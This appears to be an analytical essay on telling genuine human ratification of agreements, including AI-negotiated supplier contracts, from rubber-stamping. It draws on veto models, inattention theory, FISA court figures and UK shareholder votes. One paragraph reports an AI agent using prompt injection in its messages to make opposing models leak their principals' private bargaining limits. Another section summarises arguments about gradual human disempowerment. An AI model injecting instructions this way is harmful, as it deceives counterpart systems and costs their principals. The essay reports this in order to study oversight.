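# Measuring whether human ratification of agreements is genuine or rubber-stamp

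## What ratification is and what would make it genuine

Ratification is the step at which a person or organisation accepts, amends or refuses an agreement that someone else has negotiated for them, before it takes effect. Union members ratify a pay deal that their officers negotiated with the employer, and shareholders vote on a merger that the directors arranged. Since at least 2021, some large companies have let AI systems bargain with their suppliers, and in some of these an employee approves the result. Such an approval may be a real decision or a formality, and an outsider often cannot tell which.

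In a hypothetical case, a sauce company's AI agent negotiates with a carton supplier's AI agent over price, quantity, delivery dates and payment terms. After eleven rounds the agents settle, and a purchasing manager receives a thirty-page draft with a half-page summary and an "approve" button. She presses it after forty seconds. She may know the supplier well, have checked that price and volume were in the usual range, and have been ready to send the draft back if either was not. Or she may approve whatever arrives because sixty more drafts are waiting. The company's log entry is the same in both cases. Software of this kind already exists. NEC, the Japanese electronics company, offers a procurement agent designed to negotiate with other AI systems as well as with people.

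### The parties and the decision

In the carton deal, the sauce company is the principal, the person or body that someone negotiates for and that the agreement will bind. Its AI system is a negotiating agent, which bargains for the principal and brings back a draft. Human lawyers, union officers and diplomats are negotiating agents too. The purchasing manager is the ratifier, who decides whether to accept, amend or refuse the draft. The ratifier and principal can be the same person, as when a worker votes on her own pay deal. In a company they usually differ, so the manager may have her own reasons, such as a deadline or a savings target, to approve a draft that the company would be better off without.

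Lawyers also use "ratification" for a principal's later adoption of an act that its agent had no authority to perform. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that under English law an AI system cannot be a party to a contract, so a deal that an AI agent concludes depends on the agent having acted within its actual or apparent authority. If the agent exceeded that authority, the principal may still adopt the deal, and adoption can take very little. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* discusses a provision of the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act that lets a customer reverse an automated transaction if the provider gave no means of preventing or correcting an error. A customer who had a chance to correct the error and did not, they write, has arguably adopted the transaction as final. Silence can therefore amount to ratification in the legal sense, even though it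 is poor evidence that anyone weighed the terms.

The two senses overlap. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* lists what remains unsettled once an AI agent's authority is clear: which terms the principal agreed to, how and when acceptance occurred, and how much of the deal reflected the agent's discretion instead of legally meaningful assent. Courts and regulators apply their own tests for human involvement to settle liability and compliance. Whether the manager's approval protected her company is a separate question, and a contract can be binding even if it did not.

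### Three conditions

An approval is genuine if the ratifier understood the terms that matter, could have refused, and would have refused or changed a sufficiently worse deal. An approval the ratifier would have given whatever the draft contained is a rubber stamp. Each of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

Suppose the purchasing manager reads every draft closely, endorses the good ones and writes clear objections to the bad ones, but the ordering system goes ahead with all of them at midnight whether or not she has signed. She understands the terms and judges them on their content, but she has no power to refuse, so the company gets the same contracts it would get without her. In a milder and more common case, she is formally allowed to refuse, but if she does, the plant will run out of cartons on Friday because no other supplier can deliver in time.

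Now suppose her veto works and she uses it whenever the price is above the market benchmark, so her decisions respond to the draft. However, a clause on page 22, which she doesn't know about, lets the supplier raise the price each quarter in line with an index the supplier itself publishes. Her refusals on price are real, but the company has still bound itself to a term it would have rejected. To avoid this, she needed to know only the terms that would change the principal's decision if the principal knew about them, not all thirty pages. Most contracts have few such terms.

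Understanding an agreement and having the power to veto it are not enough to make ratification genuine either. A manager could be able to explain the indexation clause to a colleague, have full authority to strike it out, and approve the draft anyway because her bonus depends on the number of deals closed. She would also have approved a draft that was 20% more expensive. Testing her knowledge or checking her formal powers would not reveal the problem.

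If the sauce company can buy the same cartons elsewhere for 52 cents, a draft at 50 cents is worth signing even if the manager had hoped for 47. A genuine ratifier might therefore approve every draft for a year because every draft beat the alternative. A manager who would refuse only at 90 cents also literally meets the condition of rejecting a "sufficiently worse" deal, but she is of little use. Dependence on content therefore comes in degrees, and what matters is how close the point at which she would stop a deal is to the point at which the principal would want it stopped.

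A manager may also have a good reason to approve a deal without reading it, such as the agent's long record of good deals. This can be a sensible use of her time, but her signature then adds no protection beyond whatever testing gave her grounds to trust the agent. A company that treats the signature as a second safeguard is counting that testing twice.

### Why the decisive condition has to be inferred

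An auditor can look up whether the manager had authority to refuse and can question her about the clauses, but can't tell from her one decision what she would have done with a worse draft. Asking her helps only a little, since a manager who approves everything may sincerely believe that she would have noticed the problems. Evidence has to come from many decisions, or from drafts that someone has made worse on purpose.

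Such evidence would ideally show four quantities. The base rate is the share of submitted drafts that the principal would refuse if fully informed. The catch rate is the share of those bad drafts that the ratifier stops. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable drafts that the ratifier stops. Responsiveness is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate.

Suppose 1,000 drafts reach the manager in a year and a fully informed company would refuse 50 of them, a base rate of 5%. If she stops 30 of the 50, her catch rate is 60%. If she also stops 19 of the 950 acceptable drafts, her false-alarm rate is 2%, and her responsiveness is 60 minus 2, or 58 percentage points. Subtracting the false-alarm rate prevents a manager from scoring higher by refusing more drafts indiscriminately. Responsiveness is zero for a manager who approves everything, because both rates are 0%, and for one who refuses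 everything, because both are 100%.

Nobody in the company knows which 50 drafts were the bad ones, or the company would not need the manager. Observers therefore fall back on indicators, which come in five families:

- Rejection and amendment rates record how often ratifiers refuse drafts or change them.
- Review time is the interval between opening a draft and deciding on it.
- Comprehension scores give the share of questions about a draft's terms and effects that the ratifier answers correctly.
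- Planted faults are deliberately bad items that an examiner slips in front of a reviewer to see whether the reviewer catches them.
- The surprise rate is the share of approved terms that turn out to differ from what the principal believed had been agreed.

Only planted faults directly test whether a ratifier would reject a bad agreement, because the examiner knows that the agreement is bad. The other kinds of measure give indirect evidence, and a ratifier or employer who knows what the observer is counting can improve most of the numbers without improving the review.

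### What changes when AI does the bargaining

Rubber-stamping is much older than AI, but AI can increase the number of agreements a person has to review. Pactum reports in *Can AI Really Negotiate?* (2026) that its agents can handle up to 10,000 supplier negotiations at once. If each produced a draft and a reviewer spent five minutes on each draft, reading them would take about 833 hours, or more than twenty working weeks for one person. Speed compounds the problem, as Pactum's fastest closed negotiation reportedly took 87 seconds, about as long as a person takes to read a page. Agreements may also get longer, since software can write a clause that once took a lawyer an hour with almost no effort, while reading it takes as long as before.

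The difference in skill between drafter and reviewer also changes which faults reach the reviewer. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent committed to $900. Anyone who glanced at the price would have caught the error. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured how such errors vary with the quality of the model. They ran 9,840 negotiations between large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), each over a supply contract that fixed a quantity and a payment. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the mid-range models and 0.0% for the strongest.

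So better agents bring fewer drafts that a manager, or a simple automatic check of profit, can recognise as bad. The remaining faults are harder to see. When models from one developer played both sides, the buyer's average share of the joint gain was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen. Both sides can profit from a contract even when one of them has given away most of the gain, and the draft doesn't show what better terms a different agent might have won. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the human sign-off used with such systems in business, so their figures describe the drafts a ratifier might receive, not how she would respond to them. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of the negotiations. If agents nearly always return with a deal, refusals will have to come mostly from the people who review them.

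A counterpart may also have cheated in a way that leaves the draft looking normal. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) recounts an MIT-led competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One high performer used prompt injection, planting instructions in its messages that got opposing models to reveal their private bargaining positions. If an agent leaked its principal's highest acceptable price this way, the principal would receive an ordinary contract priced just under that limit. The ratifier would need the transcript, and the skill to spot the injection in it, because even a careful reading of the contract would not reveal it.

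### Formal roles and lost influence

The worry extends beyond purchasing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its institutions without any AI system seizing power. On its account, economies and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they cannot run without human work and thought. If AI replaces that work and thought, institutions will no longer depend on people in this way, and voting and buying will also lose much of their influence. Firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind firms that do not, so the pressure to hand over decisions persists even if nobody wants the final result.

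Kulveit and colleagues expect that democratic processes "might persist formally but become less meaningful". Politicians would still pass laws, but they would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Officials might still review AI systems' decisions, but those decisions could be too complex for them to follow without help from other AI systems. A manager who approves drafts she cannot assess, based on a software-written summary, is in the same position on a small scale.

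Kulveit and colleagues also call for measures of human control over economic decisions, and suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. Rubber-stamping is a problem for both measures. The carton contract had a human approver, so a naive count would classify it as a supervised human decision whether or not she had read it. Kulveit and colleagues are also pessimistic about simply requiring oversight, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around its spirit or its letter. An approver could satisfy the letter of an oversight rule with very little effort by pressing "approve" on everything.

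This argument rests on incentives and historical analogy and includes no measurements of how far the process has gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms that this scenario and a related gradual one rely on. The narrower point about ratification holds even if the forecast of catastrophe is wrong, because it assumes only that a formal power to decide can outlast the ability to use it.

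### Where AI agents negotiate now, and who signs

Businesses first used AI negotiators for contracts too small to get much attention from human negotiators. Fortune (2021) described how Walmart used Pactum's software for such contracts with its "long tail" of suppliers. Procurement Magazine (2026) reported that by July 2026 Walmart was using the software at scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts. PYMNTS named Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as companies whose AI negotiators conclude binding supplier deals, while rules for governing the agents lag behind. NEC (2026) has tested its own system within its group of companies, aiming to automate changes to suppliers' delivery schedules.

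Companies that negotiate with AI differ in whether a person approves each deal. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025), which draws on more than six years of research with companies, describes a range from AI that only assists, through systems that adjust terms within set limits while people keep the critical decisions, to systems that handle everything. Walmart's replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought goods are at the fully automated end, with no human approval. Anthropic's Project Deal, in which employees' AI agents traded the employees' personal belongings, also kept people out of the bargaining. Revilla and Saenz write that at Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement.

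O'Reilly, the technology publisher, gives a different account of Maersk, in which agents finalise freight contracts with no human intervention in any specific transaction and the agreement rate among carriers is 96%. The two accounts may concern different contracts or years, but neither gives enough detail to reconcile them. The public record therefore does not settle whether humans ratify the agreements at all in one of the world's best-known deployments, let alone whether any ratification is genuine.

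Suppliers of the software describe customers moving away from approving deals one by one. Pactum's customers set price thresholds and permitted ranges of terms before any bargaining starts, and only cases outside those limits go to a buyer. Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement start-up Lio, described a more gradual change in an October 2026 interview reported by Bao Yilong in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. At first, a person checks each proposal the agent makes in each round. As trust grows, customers raise the sum the agent may commit alone from thousands of dollars to hundreds of thousands, though human experts stay involved in the largest contracts. Both companies sell these systems, so their accounts are good evidence of how the products are meant to work but weaker evidence of how customers use them.

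Under such a scheme, people approve a mandate, the set of limits within which the agent may act, rather than each deal. The three conditions apply to mandates too. A mandate is in one respect easier to review properly, since there are few of them and no counterpart is waiting for an answer, but its consequences are harder to foresee because the people who approve it have no actual contract in front of them. The deals that still reach a person are the exceptions, and probably include a higher share of bad ones. A buyer who refuses many of them may therefore be no more careful than a colleague elsewhere who sees every draft and refuses almost none.

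Most large companies have not got this far. *Most Procurement AI Investments Are Stalling* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 240 senior procurement leaders, carried out by the research firm Foundry in January and February 2026 and sponsored by the software vendor Zycus. Of those leaders, 82% were open to AI agents negotiating purchases for them, but only 6% already had agents doing it. Walmart (2025), one of the earliest adopters, said that it was still weighing which actions agents should take alone and where human approval "remain[s] essential". A count of how often reviewers reject drafts would help most in judging the approvals that do take place, but Revilla and Saenz, O'Reilly, and Pactum do not give one, and O'Reilly's 96% is the rate at which carriers, not reviewers, said yes.

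## Theory: what a rejection rate can and cannot show

Suppose a company did publish how often its reviewers refuse the drafts that its AI agents bring back, and the figure was 6 out of 200, or 3%. Three unknowns lie behind that figure: the base rate q, the catch rate h and the false-alarm rate f. Bad drafts that the reviewer refuses make up q·h of the total, and acceptable drafts that she refuses make up (1 − q)·f. So:

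rejection rate = q·h + (1 − q)·f

An amendment rate works the same way, with "changes" in place of "refuses". The company can observe only the rate on the left-hand side, and very different reviewers can produce the same 3%.

| Reviewer | Bad drafts in 200 | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Drafts refused | Bad drafts approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 6 (3%) | 100% | 0% | 6 | 0 |
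| Weak | 40 (20%) | 15% | 0% | 6 | 34 |
| Refuses 3% at random | 40 (20%) | 3% | 3% | 6 | about 39 |
| Refuses 30% at random | 40 (20%) | 30% | 30% | 60 | 28 |

The reviewer who rejects 30% of drafts at random looks the strictest of the four. She stops 12 bad drafts, compared with the weak reviewer's 6, but she also rejects 48 acceptable ones, and her responsiveness is zero. The rejection rate, whether high or low, is therefore poor evidence of whether a review is real or a rubber stamp.

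The rejection rate becomes informative once someone has independently estimated the base rate of bad drafts. If an audit finds that 20% of drafts are bad and the reviewer refuses only 3%, her catch rate is at most 3/20, or 15%, even if every draft she refused was bad. At least 17% of all drafts were therefore bad but approved. If she refuses 30% when only 20% are bad, she must be refusing some acceptable ones.

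### Vetoes that nobody needs to use

So far we have treated the base rate of bad drafts as fixed, but it can depend on the reviewer. If a purchasing manager has refused three drafts priced above 52 cents a carton, an agent that takes past refusals into account will not bring her a fourth. Her refusals make bad drafts rarer, so her rejection rate falls towards zero. Political scientists call this an anticipated reaction.

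*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) gives the standard model of a take-it-or-leave-it vote. An official proposes a budget, and if voters reject it, a fallback budget fixed by law applies. The official wants to spend more than most voters do. A simple version, close to the one in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004), has one decisive voter who judges a budget only by its distance from her preferred amount.

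Suppose a voter would like a school budget of $6 million, the superintendent would like $10 million, and the fallback is $4 million. The fallback is $2 million from the voter's ideal, so she will accept any budget within $2 million of that ideal, from $4 million to $8 million. The superintendent knows this and proposes $8 million, the largest sum that will pass. The voter approves because this is no worse for her than the fallback. Without the vote, the budget would have been $10 million, so her power to reject the proposal cut spending by $2 million, although the record contains only a proposal and an approval.

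Cameron and McCarty conclude that one can infer nothing about the extent of veto power from how often vetoes occur. If everyone knows what everyone else wants, vetoes should never happen. A low defeat rate in UK shareholder votes, for example, would not by itself show whether shareholders have influence.

The veto's effect on the outcome depends on the fallback. With a fallback of $5 million, the voter accepts at most $7 million, so the superintendent proposes that. With a fallback of $2 million, she accepts anything up to $10 million, and the superintendent gets what he would have had without a vote. The rejection rate is zero in both cases. In the second, the voter would still refuse $11 million, so she is not a rubber stamp, but her power to refuse does not change the outcome. A manager whose plant will run out of cartons on Friday is in much the same position.

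Romer and Rosenthal also find that a large majority of voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, a result they call seemingly perverse. If every dollar needs approval, refusal means no school budget at all, and the official can use that prospect to pass a very large one. By the same logic, a company that requires sign-off on every deal does not necessarily strengthen the person who signs, because her power also depends on what she gets if she refuses.

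Anyone who never rejects an agreement can claim that the agents already anticipate what she would refuse, even if she is rubber-stamping. That claim holds only if the negotiating agent can learn her limits and adjusts its offers to them. An agent that ignores past refusals will keep bringing back the same bad drafts, and a zero rejection rate would then be much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping.

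### Why refusals happen at all

Real ratifiers do sometimes refuse. In the models, this happens mostly because the proposer is unsure what the ratifier will accept. Cameron and McCarty give an example, rescaled here to run from 0 to 100. The fallback is 0 and the proposer wants 100. A strict ratifier prefers 25, so she accepts anything up to 50. A lenient one prefers 60 and accepts even 100. The proposer can't tell which one he faces.

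If the proposer asks for 50, both lenient and strict ratifiers accept, and he ends up 50 short of what he wants. If he asks for 100, he gets all of it from a lenient ratifier and nothing from a strict one. Asking for 100 gets him more on average when the chance of meeting a strict ratifier is below one half. If that chance is 30%, he asks for 100, and 30% of his proposals fail. If it is 70%, he asks for 50 and none fail, so the group with more strict ratifiers has the lower rejection rate.

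Ratifiers can also reject an acceptable draft to get a better one. If the proposer may make a second offer, a lenient ratifier has a reason to reject 100 even though she prefers it to the fallback, because her refusal may convince him that she is strict and bring an offer of 50. In this example, the bluff is worth trying if the chance that talks collapse after a refusal is below 60%. The formula would count her refusal as a false alarm because the draft was acceptable, but she understood the draft and refused it as a bargaining move.

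It is less clear how far hidden limits protect a ratifier in repeated bargaining. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022) find some equilibria in which the veto player's private information largely cancels the proposer's power. Under some conditions, there are also equilibria in which the proposer does as well as if he could commit to his future offers. The ratifier may also not know her own interests. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023), neither side initially knows which outcome would suit the veto player best, and the proposer chooses what information to produce about it. An AI agent has similar influence over a manager's answer when it writes the summary she uses to decide.

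American presidential vetoes provide a test of these ideas, because the formal power has stayed the same while presidents' use of it has varied enormously. Cameron, in *The Presidential Veto*, reports 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992, affecting only about 2% of enactments. Among very important enactments passed while the president's opponents controlled Congress, the rate was as high as 20%. The overall rate obscures this because trivial bills far outnumber the rest. Most of Grover Cleveland's 304 first-term vetoes rejected benefits for individual veterans who did not qualify for them. A company's overall rejection rate would be similarly misleading if it counted a refused order for printer paper the same as a refused five-year supply contract.

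Cameron also points to a harder problem, which is that every president has the veto power, so researchers can't measure its effect on legislation that nobody vetoes by comparing presidents with and without it. Companies can make that kind of comparison by letting some deals through without sign-off and checking how the terms differ.

### Formal and real authority

In the agenda-setter model, the voter understands the budget perfectly, but most people who approve negotiated drafts know less than whoever prepared them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss has formal authority over projects that a subordinate proposes. The more effort she spends, the more likely she is to learn what each project is worth to her. If she does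 learn this, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommended. Otherwise she rubber-stamps his proposal, because choosing blindly among the alternatives would probably be worse. In that case, the subordinate has real authority over the decision.

In the version of the model with only two projects worth considering, the boss overrules a proposal when she is informed and disagrees with her subordinate about which project is better. If she is informed 60% of the time and they disagree 20% of the time, she overrules 12% of proposals. If she is informed 15% of the time and they disagree 80% of the time, she also overrules 12%. An attentive boss with a loyal subordinate can therefore have the same rejection rate as an ignorant boss with a disloyal one.

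Aghion and Tirole expect more rubber-stamping when the boss has too many subordinates or the decision is urgent, and AI negotiators can create both conditions. They also find that the best-run organisation always has a somewhat overloaded boss, because subordinates search harder for good projects when they expect to get their way, and an overloaded boss can't interfere much. This benefit probably doesn't carry over to software, which has no obvious reason to search less hard when someone overrules it.

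They also distinguish rubber-stamping from forbearance. A boss may study a proposal, see a small flaw and let it pass because she wants a reputation for intervening only when it matters. This looks the same in an approval log as approving the proposal unread. They suggest counting how often bosses overrule subordinates, but only with a correction for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. They also suggest looking afterwards at whom the decisions benefited, and finding out whom people in the organisation try to win over. Suppliers who lobby the purchasing manager, for example, presumably think she has some say in what is bought.

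### When it pays not to look

*Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews the economic theory that people can't take in all the information available to them, so they choose what to attend to by weighing its usefulness against the effort it takes. Someone who gathers no information makes the same choice whatever the facts are, so a ratifier who gathers none has a responsiveness of zero. Choices depend more on the facts when the stakes are higher or information is easier to get. If information is hard enough to get, or prior confidence is strong enough, a person may consider only one option.

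Suppose checking a draft costs $50 and catches every fault, and a bad deal costs $2,000. If a fraction q of drafts are bad, the expected loss from accepting a draft unchecked is q × $2,000, so checking saves money when q is above 2.5%. Over 200 drafts, checking everything costs $10,000. It is cheaper to accept them all if 2% are bad, because the four bad deals would cost $8,000, but the manager should check if 3% are bad, because the six bad deals would cost $12,000.

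A manager who follows this rule rejects nothing when 2.4% of drafts are bad and rejects every bad draft when 2.6% are, so a tiny change in the drafts can move the manager from rubber-stamping to perfect review. The threshold depends on the quality of the check and the stakes. A $50 check that catches only half the faults pays only if more than 5% of drafts are bad. If a bad deal costs $200,000 and the check is perfect, it pays above 0.025%. It can therefore be right to skim small contracts and read large ones carefully.

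The calculation works only if the manager knows the base rate, and she stops learning it when she stops checking. Suppose a software update raises the share of bad drafts from 2% to 10%. The expected loss per draft rises from $40 to $200, but her log still contains only approvals. Checking 20 randomly chosen drafts out of 200 would cost $1,000 and turn up about two bad ones, which should be enough to make her look further.

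The manager and the company may also have different amounts at stake. If checking takes $50 of the manager's effort and a bad deal costs her only $500 in lost bonus, checking is worthwhile for her only when more than 10% of deals are bad. When the rate is between 2.5% and 10%, the company wants her to check, but she has good reason not to. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict in general terms. A worker decides whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to verify the result, while the employer cares more about errors than she does. Arbitrarily small differences in workers' ability to spot errors can lead one worker to verify and another to hand over the task and check nothing. Nobody in the model is lazy, biased or mistaken about the AI, but the people who are worst at finding errors gain least from looking, and the employer can end up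 worse off than before it had AI.

Advice from an AI system can also reduce checking. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies a person who receives AI advice and then decides how much more information to buy. It scores the quality of the final decision without counting the cost of that information. Advice never makes decisions worse on average when there are only two possible situations, such as a good draft and a bad one, but it can when there are three. In the paper's medical example, a treatment greatly helps severe patients, mildly helps low-risk ones and harms those with a contraindication. Without advice, the doctor runs tests. Advice can make her confident enough to stop testing, even though the tests would have helped the patient more than the advice did.

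A contract can be bad in several ways, so the case with more than two situations is more realistic for ratification. A summary that correctly reports a good price might stop a manager from looking for the indexation clause. This is a theoretical possibility, and the model does not estimate how often it happens. But the harm can occur without bad advice, even when the person knows how reliable the advice is and draws the right conclusions from it, as the model assumes.

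### Is someone who skips the check still a party to the deal?

There is a good case that a manager who skips a $50 check because it would save only $40 is still exercising judgement. She has made a defensible decision about the deal by accepting a known risk, as people do when they buy a sealed box of screws without counting them. She could start checking tomorrow, and would if the drafts got worse or the contracts got bigger. On this view, she exercised her judgement when she decided how much to check, so it is a mistake to look for it in each signature.

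The opposing answer is that she would have signed this draft even if the supplier had doubled the price, so her signature is a rubber stamp. She may have excellent reasons for not reading it, but those reasons justify dropping the ratification step.

Both answers are right, but about different decisions. The manager is a real party to the policy of relying on the agent, but she does not genuinely ratify the individual deal. Her claim to be a party to the policy depends on her having some way to learn that the drafts have got worse, since she says she would then start checking them. If nobody samples the drafts or follows up the results, the policy has become a rubber stamp too. And if she skips checks that her company would have wanted, the policy is hers and not the company's.

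### What would identify genuine review

The formula can also be written as:

rejection rate = f + q·(h − f)

The term in brackets, responsiveness, is how much the rejection rate rises for each unit of increase in the base rate, so we can measure it without knowing h or f separately. Suppose the share of bad drafts rises from 5% to 20%. The perfect reviewer's rejection rate also rises from 5% to 20%, the weak reviewer's rises from 0.75% to 3%, and that of the reviewer who refuses 3% at random stays at 3%. Dividing each rise by the 15-point change in the drafts gives responsiveness of 100, 15 and 0 percentage points, respectively. Evidence of genuine review therefore comes from how decisions change when the quality of the drafts changes, which a single rejection rate can't show.

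*Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) makes the same argument about economic data generally. If someone picks an orange when an apple was also on offer, the choice doesn't reveal whether she noticed the apple. Caplin proposes recording how often people make each choice in each state of the world. For a ratifier, that means recording the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

To get those numbers, somebody has to judge the drafts independently of the reviewer, including the ones she approved. In the example of 200 drafts, experts could re-read all 6 refused drafts and a random 50 of the 194 approved ones without being told her decisions. If they find 9 bad drafts among the 50, about 35 of the 194 were probably bad, though a sample that small leaves a wide margin of error. If 5 of the 6 refused drafts were also bad, she caught 5 of about 40 bad drafts, or roughly 12.5%, and wrongly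 refused only one. However, the experts may miss the same faults she did. Planting known faults avoids that problem but tests her only on faults that somebody thought of.

A change of software can also help show whether a manager's refusals respond to bad drafts. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, mid-range models accepted far fewer loss-making contracts than the weakest ones did. If a company replaced a weak model with a mid-range one and its manager kept refusing 3% of drafts, her refusals probably had little to do with losses. The comparison has to cover one kind of fault at a time, because a better model's faults may be rarer but harder to spot. It also works best if she doesn't know about the change, since a manager who expects fewer bad drafts has reason to check less.

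None of this detects the influence of a veto that nobody needs to use. Detecting that requires evidence about the offers and the terms. Romer and Rosenthal proposed such a test for school budgets in Oregon. The sum a district could spend without a vote, its fallback, depended on its spending in 1916, so fallbacks varied widely between districts for reasons unrelated to current needs. If officials were exploiting bad fallbacks, districts with low ones should have ended up with higher budgets, other things being equal. A company could similarly compare the terms its agents bring back with and without a second supplier available. With AI agents, it can also read the negotiation logs. If an agent turned down 54 cents because the manager refuses anything above 52, that abandoned offer is evidence of her influence that a count of her refusals would not include.

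## Institutional records of rejection and amendment

Official figures on the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court show how much a count of refusals can miss when it covers only final drafts. The court's judges decide in secret whether the government may wiretap or search people for foreign-intelligence purposes. Like people ratifying an agreement, they approve, change or refuse drafts that someone else has written, although nobody bargains with the person under surveillance. The court approves more than 99% of applications each year, and critics have long called it a rubber stamp.

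In a letter to Congress, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gave two counts of the court's actions in 2025. The first covers the 250 final applications the department filed that included electronic surveillance. The court approved all of them and modified eight. The second count, from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, starts from proposed applications.

| Outcome in 2025 | Final applications | Proposed applications |
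| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 250 | 257 |
| Granted unchanged | 242 | 157 |
| Modified | 8 | 82 |
| Denied in part | none reported | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |
| Share changed or refused | 3% | 39% |

The gap comes mainly from the court's procedure, although the second column also includes a few applications for physical searches alone, which explain very little of it. The government must submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. The court may then raise questions or concerns, and the government may rewrite the application or withdraw it before filing a final version. The Justice Department's figures start with that final version. The courts' figures include the changes made in between, as well as proposals that the government withdrew after learning that the court would not grant them as submitted. For business records, a much smaller category, the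 court modified none of the three applications by the Justice Department's count and all three by the courts' count.

A company can easily make the same mistake. Suppose the purchasing manager tells the software team that she won't accept the quarterly price clause in the agent's first draft, and an hour later the agent submits a second draft without it. If the log starts with the second draft, it shows that she approved the agreement without changes.

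The court first tried to measure this informal traffic in 2013, when its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, wrote to Congress that 24.4% of applications submitted between July and September had changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions. The court counted changes to the information the government supplied and to the powers it received, but not corrected typing errors (Wakeman, 2013, *More FISC Details*). Since 2015 the law has required annual figures, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* divides into applications granted, modified and denied. The 24.4% and 39% figures cover different periods and use different definitions, so the rise is not evidence that the court has become stricter.

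Outsiders cannot judge how much these changes mattered, because the applications are secret. Removing a person from a list of targets and adding a missing fact about an informant could each count as a change. A court that wanted to look strict could attach a minor reporting condition to every order. There is no sign of this in the figures, but they would not reveal it if it happened. The second count is hard to reconcile with judges signing whatever arrives, but it is little evidence of how many bad applications they approve.

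### Shareholders who never said no

Until 2024, a company listed on London's main market needed its shareholders' consent to buy a business that was large relative to the company's own size. Becht, Polo and Rossi (2016), in *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?*, studied 1,264 acquisitions announced between 1992 and 2010, of which 383 required a vote. Shareholders approved every deal that they voted on.

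The stock market nevertheless treated the two groups of deals differently. Over the three days around the announcement, the buyer's shares beat the market by an average of 2.5% when a vote was required and 0.8% when it was not. Shareholders of the buyers facing a vote gained about 8 cents per dollar, or $13.6 billion in all, while shareholders of the other buyers lost $3 billion. (The second group's average return was positive even though it lost money overall, because larger companies' losses weigh more heavily in dollars.)

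Deals that require a vote are bigger, so the difference might have come from size. The rule allows a better comparison, between deals just below and just above the threshold for a vote. Regulators compared the target with the buyer mainly by assets, profits, capital, and the price offered relative to the buyer's market value. If any of these ratios was above 25%, the deal needed a vote. A company worth £1 billion could pay £240 million for a business without a vote, provided the other ratios were low enough, but had to hold one if it paid £260 million. There is little reason to expect the second deal to be much better than the first, apart from the vote.

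Becht and colleagues first compared deals whose price was roughly 15% to 35% of the buyer's value. Buyers' shares gained 3% on average with a vote and 0.8% without. The researchers then used a regression discontinuity design, which tests for a jump in results at a cut-off. They measured how far the largest of each deal's four ratios was from 25%. Among 174 deals within 25 percentage points of that threshold, returns jumped at the threshold. Returns did not jump at false thresholds five points above and below it, and neither did the other observable characteristics of buyers and deals.

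This design fails if chief executives can choose which side of the 25% threshold their deals fall on. If they were shrinking deals to avoid a vote, an unusually large number would fall just below the threshold. Becht and colleagues found no such cluster. They also found no drop in the number of deals just above the threshold, which would have suggested that executives were abandoning deals once they learned that a vote was coming.

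So the vote seems to have changed the price of deals more than their number. Buyers facing a vote paid smaller premiums for listed companies. In 14 of 20 such deals that buyers withdrew, the target went to a rival bidder not bound by the rule, often an American one. An executive who needs shareholders' consent has a reason not to overpay, and can also truthfully tell the seller that shareholders would reject a higher price. Veto models predict this anticipated reaction, and researchers could measure its effect here.

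Shareholders in the insurer Prudential effectively stopped its 2010 attempt to buy AIG's Asian life-insurance business without a vote, so a rejection rate would not include their refusal. Prudential's shares fell 22% relative to the market in two days. A large proxy adviser, a firm that advises investors how to vote, recommended rejection, and a hedge fund publicly objected. Prudential lowered its offer, AIG turned the new offer down, and the deal collapsed. Prudential's share price then recovered almost all of its loss.

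British shareholders sometimes reject what managers propose, which is some evidence that the perfect approval record is not simply the result of passivity. Computershare's *2025 European AGM Season Review* (2025) lists one company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, and eight in the next 250 that lost at least one vote on a management resolution. At Melrose Industries, 65.6% of votes went against the report on directors' pay. The year before, according to Computershare's *2024 European AGM Season Review* (2024), no FTSE 100 company lost a vote, for the first time in more than a decade. But votes on pay reports are advisory, so rejecting one has smaller consequences for shareholders than blocking an acquisition. The difference in returns at the threshold is stronger evidence against passivity.

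The study's result has several limits. When a deal crossed the 25% line, the buyer had to hold a vote and send shareholders a detailed circular approved by the regulator, and proxy advisers examined the deal. The jump in returns therefore measures the combined effect of the vote, the circular and the outside scrutiny. Share prices in the days around an announcement reflect what investors expect, not how the merged business later performs. Some of the buyers' gain may have come from the sellers, who received less. The threshold comparison uses fewer than 200 deals of medium relative size.

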